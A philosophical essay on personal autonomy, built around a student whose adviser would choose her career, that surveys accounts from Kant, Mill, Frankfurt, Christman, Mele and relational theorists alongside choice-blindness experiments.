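# Human autonomy and why people resist having their choices made for them

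## The argument and the terms it uses

Autonomy means governing one's thought and action by one's own reasons and values. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". The Greeks used it for cities that ruled themselves, and writers did not commonly apply it to people until the Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative*. Immanuel Kant then based a moral theory on autonomy, and John Stuart Mill defended something close to it without using the word. The idea now comes up wherever one party might decide for another, such as when doctors ask patients for consent, governments restrict risky behaviour or, more recently, software makes decisions that people used to make.

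People often object when someone else makes a choice for them, and they may still object after learning that the choice was a good one. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2013) mentions teenagers who feel humiliated because their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. They would probably feel almost as humiliated if their mothers had excellent taste. Pride, habit or distrust of whoever is choosing might explain this. A more flattering explanation is that people want to learn, reflect and change based on their own understanding, and a decision made by someone else does not let them.

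### The argument in four steps

Written out, the explanation runs as follows.

1. People care how they come to believe things and make choices, as well as what results.
2. They expect to learn, and to revise their aims by reflection.
3. A decision that someone else makes for them, even a right one, gives them no grasp of its reasons and can close off revision.
4. So they have reason to resist it, unless they understand it, have authorised it or can revise it.

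Suppose Ana has been offered places at a medical school and a conservatory, and must accept one by the end of the month. She leans towards music. Her adviser, who judges such choices better than she does, thinks she should study medicine. Among people in her position, those who followed the adviser were more often glad of it ten years later, by their own standards, than those who decided alone. Assume the adviser is right about Ana, and assume for now that it makes no difference whether the adviser is a person or a computer program.

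If the adviser sends in the forms, Ana becomes a medical student, which is the right outcome, and the conservatory gives her place to someone else. But she doesn't know why medicine was the better choice. The reason may have been her temperament, or how few musicians make a living. If she wonders at thirty whether to leave the hospital, she will need to know which it was, because only one of these may have changed. One meaning of autonomy listed in *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) requires people to be able to give reasons for their choices, and the only reason Ana could give is the adviser's record.

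The exceptions in the conclusion apply for different reasons. An adviser who explains the decision gives Ana the understanding she lacked, and one who gets the conservatory to hold her place for a year protects her chance to revise the decision. If she asked the adviser to decide, the decision rests on her own judgement, because an agent who follows advice still acts on her own judgement that she should follow it. *Personal Autonomy* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this point about both advice and commands.

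None of the exceptions holds in every case. If the adviser explained everything, and Ana understood it all and still preferred music, she would surely still object to being enrolled in medicine, so her objection cannot be to a lack of understanding. Authorisation has limits too. The philosopher Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, distinguishes a life in which a person goes on making their own decisions from a life they merely chose at the outset, and someone who signed over every future decision would have only the second kind. As for revision, Wall thinks people have an interest in being able to reconsider their plans when they meet new information, but also an interest in binding themselves, as they do when they marry. A career as a surgeon or concert musician takes years of not reconsidering. Ana can complain that she lost the chance to revise her plans without choosing to give it up.

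### What people want and what they have reason to want

The argument starts from what people care about and expect, and it ends with what they have reason to do. Psychologists could refute the opening premises by discovering that most people hardly mind who decides, but no experiment of that kind could show whether they ought to mind. What people want can also differ from what they have reason to want. Ana might be tired of deciding and glad to let someone else do it, although deciding would do her good. Or she might fight for control over something that barely matters. In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), Scanlon observes that some people feel a significant loss when a fine or a brief buzzer pushes them to wear a seat belt, though he considers the loss trivial.

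An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* opens by asserting that most people want autonomy, since they wish to be answerable for their own actions. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what many people want, and reflection on the concept of autonomy cannot establish it. Wall doubts that most people make living autonomously a goal. He thinks they pursue other things and, if all goes well, are autonomous in how they pursue them. His view of autonomy's value does not depend on their wanting it, since he takes autonomy to make a life go better whatever the person's attitude to it. He acknowledges that he assumes this without argument.

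Scanlon's lectures contain a fuller account of why people want outcomes to depend on their own choices. The reason is often instrumental, as when a diner orders for herself because she knows what she likes. The strength of that reason depends on how well the person can choose. In an exotic restaurant with knowledgeable friends, Scanlon might do better to let them order. Ana is in much the same position with her adviser. If instrumental reasons were the only ones, she should hand over the choice.

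But Scanlon finds reasons to want a choice even when someone else would choose better. He says a choice can have demonstrative value, because the result expresses the person who chose. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, though she would do it better, and he feels even more strongly about choosing his own career. A choice can also have symbolic value. Where people normally decide a matter for themselves, taking the decision away from someone marks that person as less than competent, which is the teenagers' complaint about their clothes. These values can also be negative. Scanlon's later essay gives the example of Sophie, the fictional mother whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live, and who would have been better off without the choice.

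Scanlon also distinguishes the value a person assigns to having a choice from the value she should assign to it, given her own values and her skill at choosing. On this view, Ana can be mistaken, by her own standards, about how much it matters that she decides.

Scanlon does not include learning on his list, though he does not claim that the list is complete. The four-step argument in effect adds it. A sceptic could object that if Ana's choosing matters because she learns from it, then choosing is a means, and there may be a better one. A good adviser could decide for her and afterwards teach her the reasons, and she might understand more than she would have worked out alone. A defender of the argument has to reply that some of the learning comes only with having to choose. Ana may not find out how much music matters to her until she is about to give it up. This reply seems right for careers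 but much less plausible for pension funds.

Wall offers a case to people who suspect that only results matter. He describes someone whose life matches her values because she would have chosen it, but who never had any control over whether she got it. He thinks this life lacks something that a self-chosen life has. He also thinks something is missing from a person's choice if she deliberates among several options and later learns that only the one she picked was ever open. Both cases rest on intuition, so a reader who doesn't feel that anything is missing will need another argument.

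### Which kind of autonomy

In everyday conversation, people who talk about autonomy are usually expressing a vague desire for freedom in some part of their lives, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy. This everyday usage combines several ideas that the argument has to distinguish.

Freedom differs from autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) ties freedom to the ability to act without constraints and, on some views, with enough resources to get what one wants. Autonomy concerns whether the desires and values that move a person are her own. If a hypnotist had planted Ana's wish to become a doctor, she would be free to study medicine or music, but she would not be governing herself. If she had chosen music after thinking it through, but every conservatory had closed, her aim would be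 autonomous but she would not be free to pursue it. Some philosophers, including Wall, hold that an autonomous life requires a decent range of options, so for them the closures would damage Ana's autonomy as well.

Moral autonomy, in the sense that comes from Kant, is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy can concern any part of a person's life. Ana's case is about personal autonomy, since neither medicine nor music is morally wrong. Most philosophers allow that a thoroughly bad person might have plenty of personal autonomy. A person can also have it in general but lack it in one area, like a smoker who runs the rest of her life well but cannot stop smoking.

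The argument should rely on basic autonomy, which is the minimal standing of a responsible, independent person who can speak for herself. Any plausible account has to grant this to most adults. Ideal autonomy, which requires freedom from all manipulation and self-distortion, may belong to nobody. If only ideally autonomous people had reason to resist, the adviser could use Ana's nerves, or her vanity about her playing, to justify continuing to fill in the forms.

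Philosophers usually divide self-government into competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires a person acts on be in some sense her own, though theories differ over what makes them so. Ana lacks competence when she has a high fever, and under the hypnotist's influence she may lack authenticity even if she reasons well. The adviser's better judgement does not show that she lacks either, because she can be competent to make a decision that someone else would make better.

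Because the adviser is right, we also need to distinguish between two parts of autonomy. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, calls them sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation, which is having the matter settled in line with one's own deep commitments. They usually go together. Enoch's examples of people who lack autonomy include someone who stumbles into a career without choosing it, even in retrospect. But an adviser who knows Ana well might put her in a career that fits her commitments better than the one she would have picked. That would give her more non-alienation but take away her sovereignty, so she can understand the decision, and even come to agree with it, and still have a complaint.

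### Influence and external determination

The argument is against external determination, where someone or something else fixes a person's beliefs, aims or actions in a way that bypasses her own judgement. It cannot be against all influence, because people always decide in response to circumstances they did not arrange, and opposing all such influence would leave no autonomy to protect. The different ways the adviser might get Ana into medical school illustrate the distinction.

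Suppose the adviser persuades Ana by showing her figures on how many students with her record leave music within five years. Ana checks the figures and changes her mind. She would not have done so without the adviser, but this is still ordinary influence, because the figures affected her decision only through her own assessment of them, and she could have found them unconvincing.

At the other extreme, the adviser overrules Ana, perhaps with the help of her parents, who are paying. Her judgement is undamaged, and her beliefs and aims remain her own. She still thinks she should study music, but someone else decides what she does regardless of what she thinks.

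Deception is harder to classify. The adviser falsely tells Ana that the conservatory has withdrawn its offer, and she reasons without error that she should study medicine. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition say that a deceiver bypasses the victim's powers of reflection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss replies that a person's reasoning is her own if she determines her own response to the considerations before her, whether or not they are true and however she came by them. Buss seems right that the reasoning is Ana's own. But the adviser fixed the result in advance by choosing a premise that would lead any sensible person to medical school. A lie that does this counts as external determination.

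The adviser can pressure Ana by sulking, bringing the subject up at every meal, and telling her how disappointed everyone will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites a medical example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, though refusing would be awkward. This sort of pressure adds a drawback to one option, which Ana can weigh like any other. As the pressure grows, it becomes coercion, which on one account begins at the point where no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

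The word "bypass" is somewhat hard to apply to these cases. Taken literally, it covers hypnosis, and subliminal advertising as people imagine it to work, but not nagging or guilt trips, because the victim is fully aware of them. If it covers every influence that is not rational, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview. The literature on manipulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry surveys has not settled on a definition between these. A rough test is enough for Ana's case: could she have weighed the real reasons, reached a different conclusion, and acted on it? When the adviser persuades her, she could. When the adviser overrules her, she can reach a different conclusion but not act on it, and when the adviser lies, she never learns the real reasons. When the adviser pressures her, she could still act on a different conclusion but would face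 consequences, and whether the pressure counts as bypass depends on how severe they are.

External determination on one occasion may also leave a person better able to govern herself later. The same entry describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that sharpens her critical thinking and opens new careers to her. The student did not decide for herself to take the class, but it made her a better judge of her own life. If medical school did the same for Ana, the adviser's interference would have added to her capacity for learning and revision. The third step therefore supports only the claim that a decision made by someone else *can* close off revision.

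## What makes a thought or choice a person's own

Ana's complaint against the adviser depends on her having had a preference of her own for the adviser to override. But other influences, perhaps a teacher or a grandmother's piano, gave her that liking for music, and the adviser could fairly ask why they deserve more respect than the adviser's. To see what a good answer would need, suppose instead that Ana loves medicine and wants to study it, and that her parents, both doctors, instilled this love in her. They gave her a toy stethoscope when she was four, told stories about grateful patients at dinner, and were visibly pleased whenever she talked about becoming a surgeon.

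Most people would say that a wish planted by a hypnotist is not a person's own, and that a wish the person grew up with probably is. Philosophers have found it hard to explain the difference.

### Desires about desires

The modern debate starts from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). An addict who gives in to a craving is doing what she wants, but she may also wish she didn't have the craving. That wish is missing from the simple view that people act freely when nothing prevents them from doing what they want.

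Teaching notes from Pomona College set out Frankfurt's definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it.

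Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions makes someone a person. He used "wantons" for creatures without them, including animals, small children and some adults. In lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare, Richard Holton finds this a bit stipulative, since an adult without such volitions would still seem to be a person.

Frankfurt compares addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving, and when he does, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought of the craving, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely and is responsible for doing so. Scanlon, writing about Frankfurt's essays, explains that the willing addict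 lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. On this account, Ana's love of medicine is her own if she wants it to move her to act, whether it came from her parents or from a hypnotist. If she wishes she could stop caring about medicine, the desire that sends her to medical school is not fully hers, even if nobody did anything wrong in bringing her up.

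In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) argues that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process by which she came to identify with them meets certain procedural constraints. Coercion and manipulation violate those constraints, so the hypnotised Ana is not autonomous, however happy she is with her new ambition. It is less clear how the constraints apply to the toy stethoscope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quote an earlier formulation of Dworkin's, which excludes influence so decisive that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". This does not help with Ana, because we are trying to find out whether to think of the choice as her own.

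The requirement of identification also has the awkward consequence that an unwilling addict could become autonomous by giving up the struggle and deciding that he likes the drug. Dworkin dropped the requirement in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) and defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. On this definition, Ana can be autonomous without ever having endorsed her love of medicine, as long as she can ask whether she endorses it and try to change it if she doesn't. This fits well with the four-step argument, whose second step is that people expect to revise their aims.

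### The regress and the implanted desire

If Ana's love of medicine is hers because she wants to have it, we can ask what makes that second desire hers. A third-order desire might endorse it, but that one would need endorsing too, and there seems to be no place to stop.

Frankfurt revised his account several times in response. He first said that a "decisive commitment" ends the series, and later that it is enough for a person to be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance about them. Gary Watson (1975) proposed that a person's standpoint consists of her judgements about what is worth doing, not her higher-order desires. But people can also feel detached from their own judgements. Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but then cannot recognise herself in doing it. If she keeps the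 child, it would be odd to say that she has lost control of herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies only one candidate for an attitude that nobody could disown, the desire to govern one's own motives. But if everyone capable of governing themselves has this desire whenever they act, they have it both when they succeed in governing themselves and when they fail, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

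In *Disputing Autonomy*, Anderson (2008) divides the responses to the regress into structural and procedural accounts. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman look to the structure of a person's attitudes, while Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele look to how she acquires them. Implanted desires are a particular problem for structural accounts, because a thorough hypnotist who gave Ana her ambition would also make her content with it, so that she felt no restlessness or resistance.

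Outside influence alone can't settle whether a desire is a person's own. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, compares two people who want to bark at people in neckties. Jack wants to because a psychologist kidnapped him and conditioned him to. Jill lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and people greet them by barking, and she barks to show respect. Both got the urge from other people, but Jill's seems to belong to her in a way that Jack's does not. A good theory has to explain which outside influences matter and why.

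### Christman's historical test

In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) looks at how desires form. He imagines a woman from a culture that fiercely taught her to aspire to nothing beyond serving her husband. She moves to a society full of opportunities for women. Her husband abuses her but tells her she can leave whenever she likes, and she stays because she wants to. On Frankfurt's account, nothing is wrong if she is content with this desire. Christman thinks she is unfree because her upbringing did not allow her to weigh her values against reasonable alternatives as those values emerged.

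In his test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed;
2. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
3. her lack of resistance did not depend on factors that inhibit self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to them;
4. her reflection, and the set of desires that results, are minimally rational.

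To be able to reflect on her desire, Ana must be able to recall in reasonable detail the reasoning or causes that gave it to her. She remembers the stethoscope and the dinners, and she doesn't need to know what was happening in her brain. Some people could uncover their motives only in therapy, and Christman accepts that they need it to be autonomous.

The condition about resistance concerns how a desire develops, not the desire that results. In Christman's example, a woman may not have wanted beforehand to fall in love with a particular man, but her autonomy depends on what she thinks of how it happened. Some everyday desires fail the condition. Christman says his own wish to sleep is not autonomous, because he would rather keep working and no amount of information about his body will make the tiredness go away.

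Factors that inhibit self-reflection include drugs and severe emotional stress. Requiring that no such factor be present also stops the regress. Ana does not have to use further chosen desires to choose the ones she has, because it is enough that nothing inhibited her reflection.

Ana's desire is minimally rational if it does not rest on obvious contradictions and her preferences are transitive, so that if she prefers medicine to music and music to law, she also prefers medicine to law. Her beliefs need not be true. Christman keeps the standard low because of Isaiah Berlin's worry that rulers who think they know what is rational will bully people in the name of their "real" selves. An outsider might well know more than Ana about medicine, but is unlikely to know more than she does about whether her desires fit together.

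The rationality condition may still require too much harmony among a person's desires. Christman uses it to explain why compulsive desires do not always undermine autonomy. On his account, a sprinter who cannot help lunging forward when the gun goes off still runs freely as long as she has no conflicting desire to stop. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) changes the example so that a shout gives her a weak, fleeting desire not to run. She has a considered policy of ignoring shouts at the starting line, because spectators have played pranks before, and she runs. Mele does not see how that desire could make her less autonomous, and he seems to be right.

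Christman assumes that the adults he is discussing did not have manipulative childhoods, which he admits is "a highly artificial assumption". He still thinks people can use the test to assess how their parents raised them. If Ana looks back at the stethoscope and the dinners and does not mind them, her love of medicine is her own, although she had no say at the time. If her parents had instead stopped speaking to her for days whenever she mentioned music, and she now objected to having been formed that way, her love of medicine would not be autonomous, however strongly she still felt it. If they had also taught her never to question them, her failure to object would not show that the love was her own.

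### Values replaced overnight

Mele's best-known case comes from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but years of careful reflection have led her to value many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann and secretly hires brainwashers, who erase the values that compete with philosophy and install Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work twelve hours a day. She approves of her new motives, and they fit together as well as Ann's do.

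An account that considers only a person's present state of mind has to treat Ann and Beth alike. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers gave Beth her new values by bypassing her capacities for controlling her own mental life.

Whether Christman's test gives the same result depends on how he words it. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele quotes a version from Christman's companion paper that does not require the person to have been in a position to reflect. The new Beth might be grateful for the brainwashing because it made her so productive, though the old Beth would have fought it. Under the four-condition version, there is no need to choose between their views, because Beth knew nothing about the process and could not have reflected on it. In answer to Mele, Christman also agreed that a person's desires should be minimally rational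 now, as well as when they formed, and he extended the test from desires to values and character traits in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993).

None of this settles what to say about children. At four, Ana was no more able to reflect on the stethoscope than Beth was to reflect on the brainwashing. Ana also had no settled values that would have led her to resist her upbringing, so the only Ana anyone can consult is the adult it produced. Her history still matters, but mainly because it affects whether she can now question her love of medicine and whether she would give it up if she found good reason to.

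### Responding to reasons

Reasons-responsive accounts hold that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Susan Wolf requires that a person be able to form, assess and revise her values by appreciating what is true and good. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask for less. They require that she recognise reasons, in actual and hypothetical situations, in a pattern that an outside observer could understand and that is at least minimally grounded in reality. She must also take responsibility for the way she makes decisions. All three were writing chiefly about moral responsibility, but their conditions also serve as conditions of self-government.

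Suppose Ana learns that she faints at the sight of blood, or spends a summer in an orchestra and is happier than she has ever been. If discoveries like these would lead her to reconsider medicine, her love of it is under her control, however it began. But her parents have given her something closer to a compulsion if nothing could change her mind. Bernard Berofsky describes inner states that undermine autonomy in this way, because they persist regardless of experience and new information.

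Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues that reasons-responsive theories do not dictate what an autonomous person must choose. Under another kind of theory, Adam and Eve are autonomous only if they leave the forbidden fruit alone. Under a reasons-responsive theory, they can eat it and still be autonomous, provided they can appreciate the reasons that bear on the choice. Knutzen also argues that theories without this requirement draw an arbitrary line between facts and values. Few would say that a man governs himself well if he walks onto a bridge without knowing that it is faulty. If ignorance of a fact can affect his autonomy, it is hard to see why blindness to the value of his own life could not.

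Othello is a problem for this view. Jealousy makes him ignore every reason to believe his wife is innocent, and he kills her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry argues that he would still be the author of the killing even if his character had made him incapable of responding to those reasons, because governing himself badly would still count as self-government.

The other difficulty is political, because someone has to decide which reasons are genuine. The adviser might claim that Ana's fondness for music shows she cannot appreciate the value of a steady income. Freyenhagen (2015) explains that liberal theorists favour value-neutral accounts of autonomy because they fear that governments will otherwise try to force people to be free. Wolf's demanding standard is easier to abuse in this way than Fischer and Ravizza's. If Ana only has to be able to notice and weigh a consideration, and need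 not give it the same weight as the adviser does, the adviser cannot treat her disagreement as incapacity.

Even when a person is responsive, how she came to hold her values still matters. Skilful brainwashers could leave Beth's new values open to revision and would still seem to have attacked her self-government. The best account may be that an upbringing has to preserve responsiveness, and that an adult who already has it can complain when somebody changes her values in a way that bypasses it.

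### Other people, and the spouse who defers

Ana might understand every reason against medicine and still not trust herself to act on them. If her parents laughed at her opinions throughout her childhood, she may assume that any doubt she has is a mistake. Relational accounts of autonomy start from how other people affect the way a person sees herself. Much of this work comes from feminist philosophy. Stoljar recounts in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* that early feminist writers distrusted the whole idea of autonomy because it seemed to promote a masculine ideal of the person.

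*Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes causal from constitutive theories of relational autonomy. On a causal theory, relationships help or hinder a person in developing and using her autonomy. On a constitutive theory, her social environment or standing is part of what her autonomy consists in. The two would treat differently a woman whose husband has the legal power to stop her working but never uses it. A causal theorist would ask how living under that power has affected her confidence, while a constitutive theorist could say that she lacks autonomy because of her legal standing alone.

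These accounts are especially useful for understanding adaptive preferences, preferences that people adjust to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes it cannot reach are not worth having. A harsher example is the happy slave, who has stopped wanting anything that slavery prevents. If freedom means being able to do what one wants, she seems freer than a slave who hates being enslaved. Berlin compared giving up desires one cannot satisfy to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off.

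Christman replies that a change of desire does not make anyone freer if the barrier forced the change. He contrasts the slave with a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave. If someone chains the door, the monk loses nothing, because he gave up the wish to leave before the chain was there. The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees, holding that a contented slave is no freer than a miserable one, even if she reached contentment by reflection. Christman suspects that people share Arneson's view because they cannot believe anyone could be truly indifferent to chains.

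Ana's love of medicine could also be adaptive. Perhaps her parents would only pay for medical school, and her interest in music faded once she understood this. But people often sensibly give up hopeless ambitions, and a thirty-year-old who no longer wants to be an Olympic gymnast has not been oppressed. On Christman's test, it matters whether Ana would have resisted the change if she had noticed it.

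The woman who stays with her husband is a harder case. In Christman's example, she refuses to listen to any reason for living differently, so she fails a reasons-responsive test as well as Christman's own. A milder case is a wife who gladly leaves the important decisions to her husband. The philosopher Andrea Westlund thinks this wife is autonomous if she is prepared to answer for herself. When a friend asks why she defers, she must take the question seriously and give reasons she is willing to defend, even if the friend finds them terrible. She isn't autonomous if she can only refer the friend to her husband.

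Westlund's view has an advantage over stricter ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that if moral status, responsibility and a voice in democratic debate depend on autonomy, then denying that people living under oppressive value systems are autonomous gives them less of all three than their oppressors. It would be perverse to discount a woman's opinion because she had been taught that it doesn't count.

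So a relational theorist would want to know how Ana's parents treat her now, and whether she could tell them that she would like to try music for a year. If they would argue with her and she would argue back, there is good reason to consider her love of medicine her own, even if it didn't start with her. Psychologists use "internalization" for the way people come to hold as their own an aim that began as an outside demand. The concept would make no sense if an aim that began outside a person could never become their own.

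### Nobody creates their own character

Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, a conclusion that threatens all of these accounts. People do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter. They would therefore have to have chosen to be that way, and they could have done so only on the basis of preferences and principles they already had. They would need to have chosen those as well, and so on without end, and nobody can complete that series of choices.

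The argument does not depend on whether the laws of nature determine everything that happens. Robert Kane thinks people want to be the ultimate producers of their own ends. He holds that nobody could be this in a determined world, and he tries to explain how someone could be in an undetermined one. Strawson would answer that chance doesn't help, because if nothing in Ana settles whether she ends up loving medicine, then she doesn't settle it either. Some philosophers say agents have a special power to cause actions without anything causing them to do so. Most others find this power obscure, since it is hard to say what the agent does to exercise it, or why it takes effect at one moment and not another.

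If Strawson is right, Ana cannot say that her values deserve respect because she created them, and she can take no ultimate credit for them. But she never needed to claim that she created them. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) grants at the outset that no person is self-made, and neither Frankfurt nor Dworkin requires anyone to be.

A sceptic could go further and say that forces outside us produced everyone's motives, and that brainwashing only makes this easier to see. Ann and Beth are alike in that respect, but they still differ in ways that matter to people. Ann developed her values over years in which she could have noticed objections and changed course, while Beth's were replaced overnight as she slept. Someone who was convinced by Strawson and stopped calling any choice a person's own would soon need another word for that difference.

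The argument also does not help the adviser, who did not create their own character either. And Ana still has to decide. Philosophers who follow Kant, including Christine Korsgaard and Hilary Bok, point out that the facts in front of Ana do not settle how much weight she should give each of them. She has to work that out, even if earlier causes determine what she concludes and does.

### Defending a choice one did not make

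Strawson's argument is about where character comes from. Experiments on "choice blindness" raise a different doubt, about whether people know why they choose what they choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the picture they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but on three of those trials he used a card trick to hand them the rejected picture instead.

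The team excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick. Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of the remaining 354 switched trials, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and two quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27% of switches. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone increasingly pointed questions and counted any switch a participant could identify, even uncertainly. The total was still no more than 26% of all switched trials. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

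Independent raters scored the participants' explanations for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for choices the participants had not made. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave their reason for the original choice, praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

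Later studies found the effect outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples and asked them to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *The Psychologist* reported that promising some shoppers their chosen product as a gift made no difference to detection. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed people's answers on a survey of moral opinions. Of those surveyed, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

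The results pose a problem for accounts that rely on reflection. In *Autonomous Agency and Social Psychology*, Nahmias describes autonomous agents as forming their principles through conscious deliberation, without undue influence from unconscious forces. Christman requires that Ana be able to recall how she came to love medicine, but she may sincerely recall the stethoscope when she was really moved by fear of disappointing her father. Westlund's requirement is also vulnerable, because the people in these experiments were willing to answer for choices they had not made.

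But most of the choices were trivial, and participants had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues say that most participants would have caught the switches if they had been asked to look for them. They do not doubt that people can form detailed intentions, and they draw no conclusion about what causes the effect. The experiments also intervene after the choice, so they leave open whether participants had reasons for it, though the people who praised the missing smile evidently did. Nobody has shown that people would miss a switch in a major choice, such as being sent to medical school after choosing a conservatory.

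Reasons-responsive accounts hold up best. Whether Ana would still love medicine after a happy summer in an orchestra depends on what she would do, and other people could find that out without relying on her explanation. The requirement to reflect still holds in a weaker form, if reflection is treated as something people do more or less accurately and may need help with. The adviser, however, can't rely as easily on Ana's later approval to justify making one of her smaller decisions for her. If the adviser chose a first-year course for Ana and she later defended it warmly as her own choice, she might be sincere, but her defence would still be poor evidence that she would have chosen the course herself.

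## Why people's values need room to develop

The second step of the argument is that people expect to revise their aims. The adviser could agree, then argue that if Ana's values are going to change anyway, her present fondness for music is a poor guide to the next forty years, and someone who can better foresee those years should choose for her. To answer, Ana needs a reason to want her values to develop through her own thinking, and some idea of what that requires.

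### Kant on remaining a minor

Kant's 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?" defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from an immaturity that is their own fault. By immaturity, he means the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. It is a person's own fault when they have enough understanding but lack the resolution or courage to use it.

Kant thinks most people remain minors because it is comfortable. They can rely on a book instead of their own understanding, on a spiritual adviser instead of their own conscience, and on a doctor to decide what they eat, so all they have to do is pay. Their guardians encourage this. Kant compares them to people who confine placid animals in a walking cart, the wheeled frame in which toddlers once learned to walk, and then warn the animals that walking alone is dangerous. He thinks the danger is not very great, since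 they would learn to walk after a few falls, but one fall frightens most of them out of trying again.

Kant is not entirely fair to these people. He says that a person whose guardians never let him try becomes really unable to think for himself, so it seems harsh to call this inability self-incurred. He also counts "the entire fair sex" among the timid, though women in 1784 faced obstacles that courage would not have removed.

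Kant's definition of a minor concerns inability, so taking advice does not make someone a minor. A person who decides to trust an adviser is still able to decide. It would be different if the adviser had already picked Ana's school subjects, friends and summer jobs, so that she had never decided anything before the two offers arrived.

Kant defends the freedom to revise one's beliefs most directly in his discussion of churches. He asks whether a synod could bind itself by oath to an unchangeable creed in order to keep permanent watch over its members, and answers that the contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties ratified it. He argues that no age may prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors, because human beings are meant to make that progress. Kant's test for a law is whether a people could impose it on itself. A people could accept a fixed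 religious order for a short time while it waited for a better one, provided everyone remained free to criticise it in print. But it could not agree, even for a single lifetime, to a permanent order that nobody was allowed to question publicly. An individual may likewise postpone enlightenment for a while but may not renounce it.

This freedom to criticise is compatible with a good deal of obedience. An officer on duty must follow orders, a citizen must pay taxes, and a clergyman must teach his congregation the creed of the church that employs him. Kant calls reasoning within such a role the private use of reason, and he lets the authorities restrict it tightly. But each of them may also write as a scholar for the reading public and say that the order, the tax or the creed is mistaken. By analogy, Ana's parents might make her finish a year of medical school she had started, and her values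 would still have room to develop as long as she could conclude, and say, that she should never have gone.

### Mill on custom and choice

Kant relies on a claim about what human nature is for, and a reader who doubts that it is for anything will want another argument. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), offers several. His third chapter is about custom, and he doesn't pretend that people should live as if nobody had learned anything before they were born. Customs are evidence of what experience has taught others, and they deserve some deference. But Mill gives three reasons against following a custom merely because it is one:

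1. The experience behind it may be too narrow, or people may have misinterpreted it.
2. They may have interpreted it correctly, but it may not suit this person, since customs fit customary circumstances and customary characters.
3. Even if it is a good custom and suits the person, following it merely as custom develops none of the abilities that distinguish human beings.

An adviser with a long record who knows Ana well can meet the first two, and only the third still holds if the adviser is right.

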